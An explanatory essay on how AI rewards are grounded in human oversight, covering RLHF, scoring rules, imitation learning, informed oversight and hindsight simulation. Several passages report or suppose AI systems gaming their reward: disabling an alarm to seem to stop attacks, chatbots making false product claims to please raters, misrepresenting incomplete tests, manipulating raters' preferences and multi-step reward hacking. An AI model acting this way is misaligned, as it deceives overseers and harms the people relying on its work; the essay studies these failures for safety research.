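# What grounds an AI system's reward in human oversight

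## What does it mean to ground an AI's reward in human judgement?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its outputs. Each output receives a number, called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely. The trained system, seen as a rule that turns situations into actions or answers, is called the *policy*. Companies that build language models use reinforcement learning to turn a program that only continues text into one that answers questions, writes working code or gives advice.

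A reward's *grounding* is the human judgement or observed event that serves as its final check. Grounding matters because a policy learns whatever its reward measures, including the reward's mistakes. In chess, the rules determine who won, and programmers can run code against a set of tests. Advice has no comparable rules or tests, so somebody has to judge it or wait to see how things turn out.

Suppose a hospital director asks an AI in January whether to replace the hospital's patient-records system. A new system would be expensive and disrupt the wards for months, but it might prevent errors for years afterwards. The results will come in December. The director is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the AI acts. The *overseer* is whoever or whatever issues the reward, which could be the director, a rater hired by the AI's developer, or people working with AI tools. The AI's answer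 may be a recommendation ("replace it, one ward at a time") or a forecast ("there is a 70% chance that every ward will be using the new system by December"). Developers score the two differently.

### From comparisons to a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a prompt $x$ is the situation and a response $y$ is the action. The policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the average reward $r(x,y)$. The difficulty is defining $r$, because nobody can write down a formula for the quality of advice about hospital software.

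Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by estimating $r$ from people's judgements. In the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Developers usually first train the model to copy answers that people wrote. Then they show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

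One of their examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

A *reward model* turns many such choices into scores. It is often a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links the scores to the choices:

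$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer that the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5 (invented numbers). The difference is 1.5, and $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a rater will pick Ramaphosa. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked Ramaphosa, the penalty is $-\ln 0.82$, or about 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the penalty 1.70. The algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic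 regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no result, on reward differences.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it would still be 82% if both were 100 points higher. A reward of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself. If the director's plan scores 2.0, raters would probably prefer it to a plan that scores 0.5, but the score is not evidence that the plan is good. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the reward model as a proxy, which developers should test on comparisons they held back from training and on the behaviour it produces.

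The formula also assumes that a single number per answer lies behind people's choices. The RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists ways real preferences break that assumption. They change during and after labelling, depend on framing, have several dimensions that the score reduces to one, and can be circular on complex matters. Circular preferences are the clearest failure. If the director prefers a cheap plan to a fast one, the fast one to a safe one, and the safe one to the cheap one, no three scores can reproduce the pattern. If the three preferences are equally firm, the best fit gives every plan the same score and predicts even odds in each comparison.

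A less obvious weakness of the PRISM pair is that GPT-4's answer was not only correct but also longer and more cautious, and the user's click does not show which of these qualities influenced the choice. If correct answers in the data also tend to be long, the reward model may end up rewarding length.

In the last stage the reward model stands in for the raters. It scores fresh answers that no person has read, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores. Push hard enough and the policy arrives at answers that the reward model overrates. The usual safeguard, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is to subtract a charge for straying:

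$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the one that learned from human-written answers. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty limits the damage that a poor reward model can do, but it adds no information about what people want.

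### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts can be scored without human raters once the outcome is known. The standard method comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that scoring systems tempted weather forecasters into "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. Brier proposed having forecasters state probabilities and penalising the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

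Suppose the AI gives a 70% chance that every ward will be using the new system by December. If they all are, the penalty is $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$. If they are not, it is $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% costs 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original version adds up the penalties for "yes" and "no", and so comes out twice as large.)

Two lines show why the score rewards honesty. Let $p$ be the forecaster's real belief and $q$ the probability that the forecaster reports. The expected penalty is

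$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$
$$=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

If a forecaster believes an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$, the expected squared-error penalty is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when $q=p$. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it expects a penalty of 0.21. Reporting 90% raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) writes the same expectation with the sign reversed, as a reward, and applies it to training models to state how likely their answers are to be right.

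A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives an example of a natural-looking rule that is not proper, which pays a meteorologist in proportion to the probability they gave to the actual outcome. A meteorologist who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected payment of $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$. Reporting 100% raises it to 0.70, so an AI trained on this rule would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

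A proper scoring rule rewards knowledge as well as honesty, so honesty alone is not enough for a good score. Brier published ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to forecast 30% every time, for a penalty of 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The actual forecasts received a penalty of 0.19.

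### What separates one grounding from another

Raters' comparisons and observed outcomes are two of the things that can ground a reward. The options differ in who judges, when, with what help, and whether someone actually makes the judgement or a model only predicts it.

Preference labels can come from ordinary annotators, experts, other AI systems or automatic checks, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*. These judges differ in what they know. A hired rater can tell a clear memo from a muddled one but may not know what a day's outage does to an emergency department. The department's director knows, but has no time to rate thousands of memos. An AI rater is cheap, but using one only postpones the question of grounding, because its judgements also need to be checked against something.

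An AI's reward must ultimately rest on human judgement, at least where values are concerned. *Human AI Complementarity* argues that this is nearly true by definition, because if no human would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action is not in line with human values. The argument allows that people misread their own values and what follows from them, and it does not extend to matters of fact. For example, we can observe whether the wards were using the new system in December, but the director has to judge whether the gain justified the disruption.

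The overseer can rate the advice in January, based on the plan, or in December, based on the results. Rating in January is prompt, but the rating can be no better than the overseer's own expectations. By December the overseer can see what happened, but the results depend partly on luck. A sensible plan may fail because the supplier went bankrupt, and a reckless one may succeed.

*What help does the director have?* The director might read the AI's memo alone, hire a consultant, have other AIs check the cost estimates line by line, or listen to two AIs argue opposite sides. Good help lets the director judge better than they could alone, but it also makes the reward depend partly on the helpers.

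A reward can come from a judgement that a person makes or from a prediction of one. In RLHF, people judge a sample of pairs, and the rewards in the last stage are predictions of judgements that nobody makes. A developer could instead have the director decide some randomly chosen cases, or train the AI to predict a decision that the director will make later and then compare the prediction with the decision. The distinction matters most when the policy starts producing kinds of answer that the raters never saw, because the reward model still scores these answers even though nobody has judged anything similar.

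### The three gaps

Training relies on people for more than ratings for the reward model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, finds human judgement at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to auditing finished systems, and considers the cognitive and social side of those judgements badly under-examined. It names biased judgement, contested values and limited attention among the bottlenecks. For grounding a reward, the difficulties amount to three gaps that any proposed source of grounding has to close.

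The overseer may not understand the AI's work. Methods for supervising AI whose work people cannot check unaided are called *scalable oversight*. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* argues that people who evaluate a complex task may have false beliefs about what the AI did, and that their feedback then misleads anyone who tries to infer their values from it. Suppose the AI tests the transfer of only one ward's old records, but its memo gives the director the impression that it tested them all. The director sincerely gives the work a high rating, and training then rewards the AI for the incomplete test. Hiring more raters does not help if they all form the same false impression, because averaging their ratings reduces random errors but not shared ones.

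The result may come too late. Brier's colleagues at the US Weather Bureau forecast rain over six-hour periods, so they could be scored within the day, but the director has to wait eleven months. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of how much the Earth will warm over the 21st century, where a proper scoring rule can't help anyone who needs a well-trained forecaster now. A developer can train on questions that resolve quickly and hope that the skill carries over to slow ones, but can't check whether it has until some slow ones resolve. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* raises the further concern that if a model cares only about doing well in ways that people can verify soon after it answers, it may be hard to get useful work from it on questions that resolve much later. Some results never come. If the director keeps the old system, nobody will learn in December how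 the new one would have done.

The AI may influence the judge, even without lying. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with an example from the economics of persuasion. A prosecutor knows which of 100 defendants are guilty. The judge knows only that 30 of them are, and wants to decide as many cases correctly as possible. The prosecutor wants convictions, and full disclosure would produce only 30. Instead, the prosecutor picks 29 innocent defendants at random, groups them with the 30 guilty ones, and truthfully tells the judge that 30 of these 59 are guilty. Each of the 59 is now slightly more likely to be guilty than not, so the judge convicts them all. The judge has reasoned correctly from true statements and gets 71 cases right, one more than by acquitting everyone.

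An AI that chooses which other hospitals' experiences to include in its memo is in the same position as the prosecutor. When its reward depends on the director's verdict, anything that improves the verdict raises the reward, whether it makes the advice better or only makes it look better. Training can reinforce habits that merely impress the director even if the AI doesn't intend to impress, though a reward-seeker, an AI whose aim is the reward itself, would have a motive to look for them.

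Measures that narrow one gap can widen another. An AI assistant that explains the memo helps the director understand it, but also adds another party that can choose what the director sees. Delaying the rating until December gives the director facts that don't depend on what a memo includes, but leaves the AI without a reward for eleven months.

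## What does an AI learn from copying people?

The most direct way to ground an AI in human judgement is to have it copy what people do, without using a reward. In *imitation learning*, developers record the situations a person faced and what the person did in each, then train a policy to give those actions a high probability. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopters and robots because it is often simple to demonstrate a task and hard to design a reward for it, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out.

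With $n$ recorded runs of $T$ steps each, training looks for the policy

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi\left(a_t^i\mid x_t^i\right)$$

where $x_t^i$ is the situation at step $t$ of run $i$ and $a_t^i$ is what the person did there. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to all the recorded actions together, so this is maximum likelihood, the ordinary statistical method for fitting a model to data.

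Suppose the records cover ten hospital directors who faced nearly the same choice, and seven of them replaced their systems. A policy that chooses "replace" with probability $q$ scores $7\ln q+3\ln(1-q)$. The score is −7.6 at $q=0.9$ and −6.9 at $q=0.5$, and it peaks at −6.1 when $q=0.7$. The logarithm is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the policy scores highest when it matches the real frequencies. But the 70% only describes what directors did, so if they buy new software too eagerly, the policy learns to do the same.

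By this standard the AI is right when it does what the person would have done. Nobody has to wait until December to find out, because the decisions are already on file. Nobody rates the AI's memo either, so training doesn't reward the AI for making the memo look better than it is. Forecasts work the same way: an AI that copies experienced IT managers is right to say 70% if they would have said 70%, whatever the wards are using in December. (Predicting the director's own later decision is a different matter, because the director eventually makes it.)

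### How small errors add up

Suppose the hospital goes ahead and the AI runs the project, making one decision a week for 50 weeks. It learned from the files of good project managers, and it departs from what they would have done in one decision out of a thousand. Because a mistake changes the situations that come after it, the expected number of mistakes per project can exceed $50\times0.001=0.05$. For example, good managers rarely let the transfer of patient records fall three weeks behind, so their files hold few examples of how to catch up.

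Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound for a policy that copies recorded behaviour:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2e$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $e$ is the error rate. For $T=50$ and $e=0.001$, the extra cost can reach $2500\times0.001=2.5$, fifty times the naive figure. The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that $e$ is the average rate of disagreement over the situations the *expert* meets. It doesn't assume that mistakes can be repaired.

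In the worst case, the AI makes all its errors in the first week. A 5% chance of error that week still averages 0.001 per week over the 50 weeks, but if a bad first week ruins every week of the project, the expected number of extra ruined weeks is $0.05\times50=2.5$. Mistakes also grow quadratically with the length of the task in less contrived cases. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. With an error rate of 0.001, the model makes about 1.23 mistakes in 50 items when it is fed its own outputs, compared with 0.05 when it is always given the correct previous item.

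Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gets the expert to label the situations that the AI itself reaches. Developers first train a policy on the expert's own runs. They let that policy act, ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it got into, add the answers to the data and retrain, then repeat. A policy with error rate $e$ in the situations it reaches itself satisfies

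$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uTe$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u=1$ the extra cost is at most 0.05. If a slip can cost five weeks' worth of trouble, it is 0.25, and if a slip can ruin the whole project, $u$ is 50 and the bound is back at 2.5. So the improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. It also depends on achieving the same $e$ in messier situations, which the extra labels make possible but don't guarantee. And somebody has to supply the labels. A manager may find it hard to say what they would do in week 30 of a mess that they would never have got into.

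The $T^2$ is less inevitable than it looks. Foster and colleagues start from the number of recorded runs instead of from an error rate, and show that maximum likelihood on recorded behaviour keeps the extra cost within a constant multiple of

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the range of the total payoff over a run and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. The length of the run appears only through $R$. If every week can cost up to 1, then $R=T$ and the cost grows in proportion to $T$, with no extra labelling. The improvement comes from analysing whole runs instead of single steps: a policy that fits enough complete projects will seldom depart from the manager at any point in a new one.

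This result requires that the expert's exact policy be among the candidates, that the expert always do the same thing in the same situation, and that the same policy be used at every step. Project managers surely don't meet the second condition. For experts whose choices vary, Foster and colleagues find that the quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense of $u$. Their experiments used trained AI policies as the experts on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The copies did no worse on longer tasks once the researchers had put the rewards on a common scale.

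### Why copying stops near human level

An AI that copies a company director perfectly also copies the director's mistakes. If the director would have missed a bad clause in a supplier's contract, training counts it as an error when the AI notices the clause. A copy can still be useful because it is cheap to run, fast and available at night, and a copy of many specialists may know more than any one of them. But training by imitation never pushes the AI towards an answer that no person would have given. Developers can raise this limit by training the AI to copy a person who has AI help.

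The copy may also be unable to learn over long periods as people do. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, imagines training a language-model-style network to copy another AI as it learns an Atari game over a million steps. The learner improves by changing its weights, but the copy's weights are frozen once training ends, so it would have to reproduce all that learning in its temporary activity alone, which Byrnes considers impossible in practice. By this argument, a model can imitate a person as they are today but not the years they spend building up a new field of knowledge. One commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself and read them back, so it isn't limited to what it can work out in one pass. Byrnes answered that notes on an unfamiliar subject are no more use to the model than an unfamiliar textbook. They disagree about how much new understanding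 a model can hold outside its weights, and a thought experiment probably can't settle that.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose a way to get writing somewhat better than a typical human's from a model that predicts text. The model has learned from many authors in many circumstances, and the user can choose the circumstances through the prompt, because the model predicts how a document that starts that way would probably continue. The director could supply the title page of a report by twelve specialists who spent a year studying records systems at forty hospitals. No such team exists, but a good enough predictor would write roughly what the team would have written.

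When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model produced a report announcing a full solution. A prompt can specify only what a document looks like, and a report that announces a solution may not contain one. They think that even with ideal prompts, conditioning a model is safe only up to the level of work that some conceivable person or group of people could produce.

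### Are good predictors of people safe?

Beyond that limit, the most likely author of the document is no longer a person. Hubinger and colleagues compare asking for an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990, when the players would have been human, with asking for one in 2022, when they would almost certainly have been computers.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this happens. Say the model gives a 0.1% chance that an AI wrote any given report, and that half of AI-written reports would reach the requested quality. If one human report in ten is that good, the chance that an AI wrote the requested report is about 0.5%. If only one human report in 100,000 is that good, the odds become

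$$\frac{0.001\times0.5}{0.999\times0.00001}\approx 50$$

to 1 in favour of an AI. The model would then write what it expects an AI to write, and that AI might not have the reader's interests at heart. The predictor needn't be brilliant for this to matter. As Hubinger and colleagues put it, nobody should trust a human researcher who was doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would.

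Researchers have considered several remedies. A user could describe a world in which AI progress has stalled, perhaps because a disaster destroyed the chip factories. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, though a malign AI could still get people to write what it wanted. Users could also ask the model for less. The first remedy fails if the described world is too unlikely. If the model assigns a 1% chance that a powerful AI already exists and can fake any evidence, then a description of a world with a probability well below 1% is more likely to be fake than true. The researchers concede that, without some way around this problem, the method is safe only in worlds that would have been safe anyway.

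Another worry is that training could build a planner inside the predictor without anyone understanding what it plans for. Predicting a skilled project manager's plan may itself require planning, if only to decide which considerations are worth working through. The planner might be good at planning but only mediocre at working out what the manager wants. The predictor would then do well on familiar cases but produce capable plans for the wrong goal on new ones.

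Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments of this kind, but only where the feared result is human extinction. They start from the observation that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. An AI that did so would be imitating humans very badly, which training strongly discourages. One of the six arguments is that an inner planner would seize resources to predict better. They answer that the planner's choices have only ever affected the computation it runs in, so the simplest model it could form of its own actions would leave out the outside world.

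Cohen and Hutter also consider a planner that imitates well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. Such a network must contain a part that predicts what a human would do, and during training the planner only passes on that prediction, which they note takes no intelligence. Since the planner doesn't improve accuracy, they expect training to remove it gradually or use its space for something more useful.

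Their case is strongest for an accurate imitator that learned only from people. They note, for example, that a person who writes a story about an AI conquering the world doesn't know how to conquer it, so neither would a copy of the writer. That reply is weaker once the training text includes the work of capable AIs, the situation Hubinger and colleagues have in mind. It also barely addresses a half-accurate predictor in a situation unlike its training data. One answer to the second problem is an imitator that asks for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove that if an event would be unlikely with the human acting throughout, its probability stays bounded when such an imitator acts instead, and that requests for help quickly become rarer.

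Experience so far supports the optimists about inner planners. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger writes that training on pure prediction has kept producing predictors rather than agents, even as scale has increased substantially. He had put the chance that this stage alone leads to catastrophe at 5–10%, and he lowered it to 1–5%. He is more worried about what happens when developers add rewards.

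### Imitation in current training

Developers add rewards, but they still start from imitation. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the usual sequence at companies like Anthropic, where they work. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a large collection of text, and in doing so learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and AIs that appear in it. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and they leave open whether the underlying model has any agency of its own.

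If the account is roughly right, a chatbot is already a prediction of an AI, so what people have written about AIs affects how it behaves. When Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". This is the stock example of a dangerous AI goal, and the model is very unlikely to have learned it from being trained as an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of writing about AIs directly, by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of it. The models misbehaved notably more when given extra documents about misaligned AI, and less when the extra documents were about well-behaved AI.

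Imitation also limits later training, through the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, note that all the leading language models of the time were trained with such a penalty, and argue that it can fail because the reference model only predicts what people do. Suppose the project manager would never delete the old records before testing the new ones, but in an unfamiliar situation the reference model gives that action a 1% chance. A policy that always deletes them incurs a penalty of $\tau\ln 100$, or about $4.6\tau$, so it gains by deleting them whenever doing so adds more than that in reward. If the reference model had put the chance at one in a billion, the penalty would have been about $20.7\tau$.

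## What does an AI learn from people's ratings, and when should they rate?

An AI that copies hospital directors can only suggest what some director might have suggested. If the director rates the AI's suggestions instead, the AI can suggest anything, and training reinforces whatever earns a high rating. Suppose the director is choosing between replacing the whole records system in spring and keeping the old one, and the AI proposes first running the two systems side by side in the outpatient clinic for six weeks. Hardly any director in the files did this, but a director who reads the proposal may see at once that it is better than both options.

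Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, proposed in 2014 that an AI should take whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. To rate a plan with long-term effects, the overseer has to predict what the plan will lead to and judge how good that would be. An AI trained this way passes over plans whose results the overseer would like but can't foresee.

Christiano prefers comparisons to scores because the errors in two separate scores can be much larger than a small difference between them. For example, estimating Alice's happiness a year from now with and without a cup of coffee, then subtracting, would be a hopeless way to find out what the coffee does for her. Comparisons can also set the reward directly. Two copies of the AI each propose a plan, the director picks one, and the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. This works even if the director's preferences run in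 a circle, from cheap to fast to safe and back to cheap. At the game's equilibrium, the AI proposes each of these three plans a third of the time and never proposes a fourth plan that loses to all of them.

### Actions that work for reasons the rater can't see

Approval stops being a reliable reward when the AI understands its action better than the rater does. Christiano's example is an AI that protects a computer system. The owner gives it a high reward when there seems to have been no attack, so the AI looks for actions that will lead the owner to believe there was no attack. Disabling the alarm earns as much reward as stopping the attackers. The owner could watch everything the AI sends over the network and still see only a stream of bits. Christiano calls the task of giving the overseer enough knowledge to judge such actions *informed oversight*. In its strict form, the overseer has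 to know everything the AI knows.

The computer scientist Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action they don't understand. Christiano answered that this would make the AI uncompetitive. Some actions work reliably even though it is very hard to find out why, and an AI can learn to recognise them from patterns across its training cases. Giving the overseer more help may not be enough, because by the time the overseer understands one such action, a more capable AI will have found others that are harder to explain.

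Dai also suggested that the AI could explain its reasons. That helps when the action is good, but sometimes the overseer needs a hint about why an action is bad, and the AI that proposed it has no incentive to give one. A second AI might have one, which is the idea behind debate. Some of what the AI has learned may also be too diffuse to explain.

The hardest case in the exchange was an action that the overseer approves only because it has worked before. Christiano argued that the AI may again know something the overseer doesn't, such as why the results only looked good. Dai replied that people run this risk in their own decisions. Someone with a faulty attack detector might try several ways to protect a network, find one that happens to fool the detector, and use it more. Christiano granted that reasoning from what has worked before is too important to give up, and that it brings the risk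 back even when nobody rates the results. He thought people were safer when deciding for themselves, because they usually understand why their more sophisticated decisions work.

The amount of searching also matters. If one protective measure in 100,000 fools the detector, a person who tries a dozen has about a 0.01% chance of finding one. A training run that tries a million should find about ten, and it will reinforce each one.

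### When the rater misreads what the AI did

Raters can also be wrong about what the AI did. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters believed it had grasped the ball and gave it a good rating. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes crediting such a rating to the behaviour the rater believed they saw, so that it correctly counts as evidence that the rater likes grasping.

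The formal version describes a piece of behaviour by its features. Let $f_k$ be how much of feature $k$ is really there, $b_k$ how much the rater believes is there, and $w_k$ how much the rater cares about it. Then

$$\text{rating}=\sum_k w_k b_k,\qquad \text{true value}=\sum_k w_k f_k.$$

The developer sees the rating and wants to work out the weights. One example is computer code with four features: security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The ratings below come from invented weights of −5, −2, 1 and 3.

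| Code | Security hole | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D, as the rater sees it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D, in reality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The first three ratings determine the last three weights. D has a security hole but still scored 3, the same score its validity alone would earn. A developer who assumes that the rater noticed everything will conclude that security holes have a weight of zero, and will train an AI that has no incentive to avoid them. A developer who knows that the rater missed the hole learns only that these ratings contain no information about security holes, so the true weight could be anything, even positive.

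Suppose we add a program E with the same real features as D, but with a hole that the rater spots. Its rating is $-5+3=-2$. The developer who knows what the rater believed can then recover the weight of −5. The developer who doesn't know this has two programs with identical features and ratings of 3 and −2, and the best compromise is a weight of −2.5, half the true value. More generally, the ratings determine the true value of every behaviour if any combination of features that really occurs can be produced by adding and subtracting the features the rater believed the examples had.

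Finding out what raters believe is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the features a person thinks in. The proposed solution is a richer model, perhaps built from the internal features of a large AI system, that a simple linear formula can translate into the person's own terms. This proposal comes without experiments. It also doesn't remove the difficulty of informed oversight, because the developer still has to know which records the AI tested to know that the director wrongly believes it tested every ward's records.

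### Rating in January or in December

A director who knows exactly what the AI did can still be wrong about what results it will have. *Foresight evaluation* means rating the memo in January by its expected results, and *hindsight evaluation* means rating it in December by what happened.

Suppose a successful replacement is worth 10, a failed one is worth −10, and the true chance of success is 40%. Going ahead is then worth $0.4\times10-0.6\times10=-2$ on average. A director who reads an honest memo keeps the old system, and the result is 0. A director who reads a rosy memo believes the chance is 90% and goes ahead. In January the project looks worth $0.9\times10-0.1\times10=8$, so the rosy memo seems better than the honest one. By December the projects that went ahead on rosy memos have averaged −2, which is worse than the 0 from the honest memo.

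Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trace the problem to the rater's beliefs about what will happen. The foresight value of a piece of advice is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is after reading the advice, so the AI can raise its reward by changing what the rater believes. The hindsight value uses outcomes that the rater's beliefs can affect only by influencing what they decide to do.

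December ratings are noisy as well as slow. Each replacement scores either 10 or −10, and with a 40% chance of scoring 10, the standard deviation is about 9.8. A developer would need about 100 hospitals that took the rosy advice to distinguish an average of −2 from 0 with ordinary statistical confidence.

### Showing raters simulated consequences

Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating the outcome. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), a person gets advice and makes a decision, an AI model simulates what follows, and only then does the person rate the advice. They argue that this helps even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the advice can't influence the simulation's errors. If a language model runs the simulation, one way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of its prompt.

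They tested the idea on a shop's chatbot. The customer needs a product with a particular feature but can't see which products have it. The chatbot usually has information about the products' features. A customer who buys a product with the feature scores 1, one who buys a product without it scores −1, and one who buys nothing scores 0. If price matters too, the score for a suitable product is the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. So a customer who pays $1,486 when a suitable television costs $1,021 scores 0.69.

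Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy, and compared the service at two shops. It made one set of comparisons right after the conversation and another after learning whether the purchase had the required feature. Liang and colleagues trained two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots, and collected 11,000 comparisons for each.

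With immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while their real benefit fell below zero. In one case, a customer wanted an 8K television, but all three sets on offer were 4K. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said two were 8K, and the customer bought one, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said none were, and the customer bought nothing.

Liang and colleagues then tried the chatbots on 200 people, with ten people per chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

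| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying because on-the-spot satisfaction was practically the same for both chatbots, although one made false claims in 80% of the scenarios and the other in none. A developer who looked only at that row would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The effect carried over to TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test unrelated to shopping, where training with hindsight raised the models' scores and training on immediate ratings lowered them.

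The human study shows that simulated raters can produce a chatbot that real people are better off with. It is weaker evidence of how well people's own hindsight ratings would train one. Participants chose from a few fixed questions and read pre-generated answers. The setting also suits simulation unusually well, because the simulator could look up whether a television was 8K. To simulate December at the hospital, it would have to guess about suppliers, staff and software. If its guesses are too optimistic about all new systems, the AI can't exploit the error by rewording the memo, but the AI still learns to recommend too many new systems.

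### How hindsight rewards manipulation

A chatbot can't turn a 4K television into an 8K one after the sale, but an AI that runs the hospital's project for eleven months can change what the director finds in December. If the December rating sets the AI's reward, the AI can increase it by choosing what the monthly reports cover, moving problems to wards that nobody inspects, or gradually persuading the director that long delays are normal.

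By the time people rate an outcome, the AI may have changed what they want. In one thought experiment, an AI shows people an advertisement that leaves them obsessed with paperclips. Someone who foresaw this would reject the advertisement, but the people it has changed are delighted with it. Rating in hindsight therefore rewards an AI for manipulating raters into liking what happened.

One compromise is to base predictions on past results but have people judge the plans in advance. Developers train a model on past projects to predict what each plan would lead to. In January, the director compares the outcomes predicted for December and picks the best, before living through any of them. But if the predictions consist mainly of staff reports and satisfaction surveys, the director ends up trusting the opinions staff are predicted to hold in December, which reintroduces hindsight. Predictions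 of things that are harder to fake, such as waiting times or lost records, leave more of the judgement to the director in January.

Predicted futures are harder to judge the more distant and strange they are. Christiano expects the judgements to stay manageable if people only have to decide what they want to happen next and which influences they welcome, leaving later questions to their later selves. He is less confident that people would do this well.

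### Rewarding one step at a time

Foresight can also limit what the AI plans for. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. The paper calls reward hacking multi-step if it takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, the hospital's AI could drop an awkward measurement from the project's statistics in March and get a better rating for the project in December.

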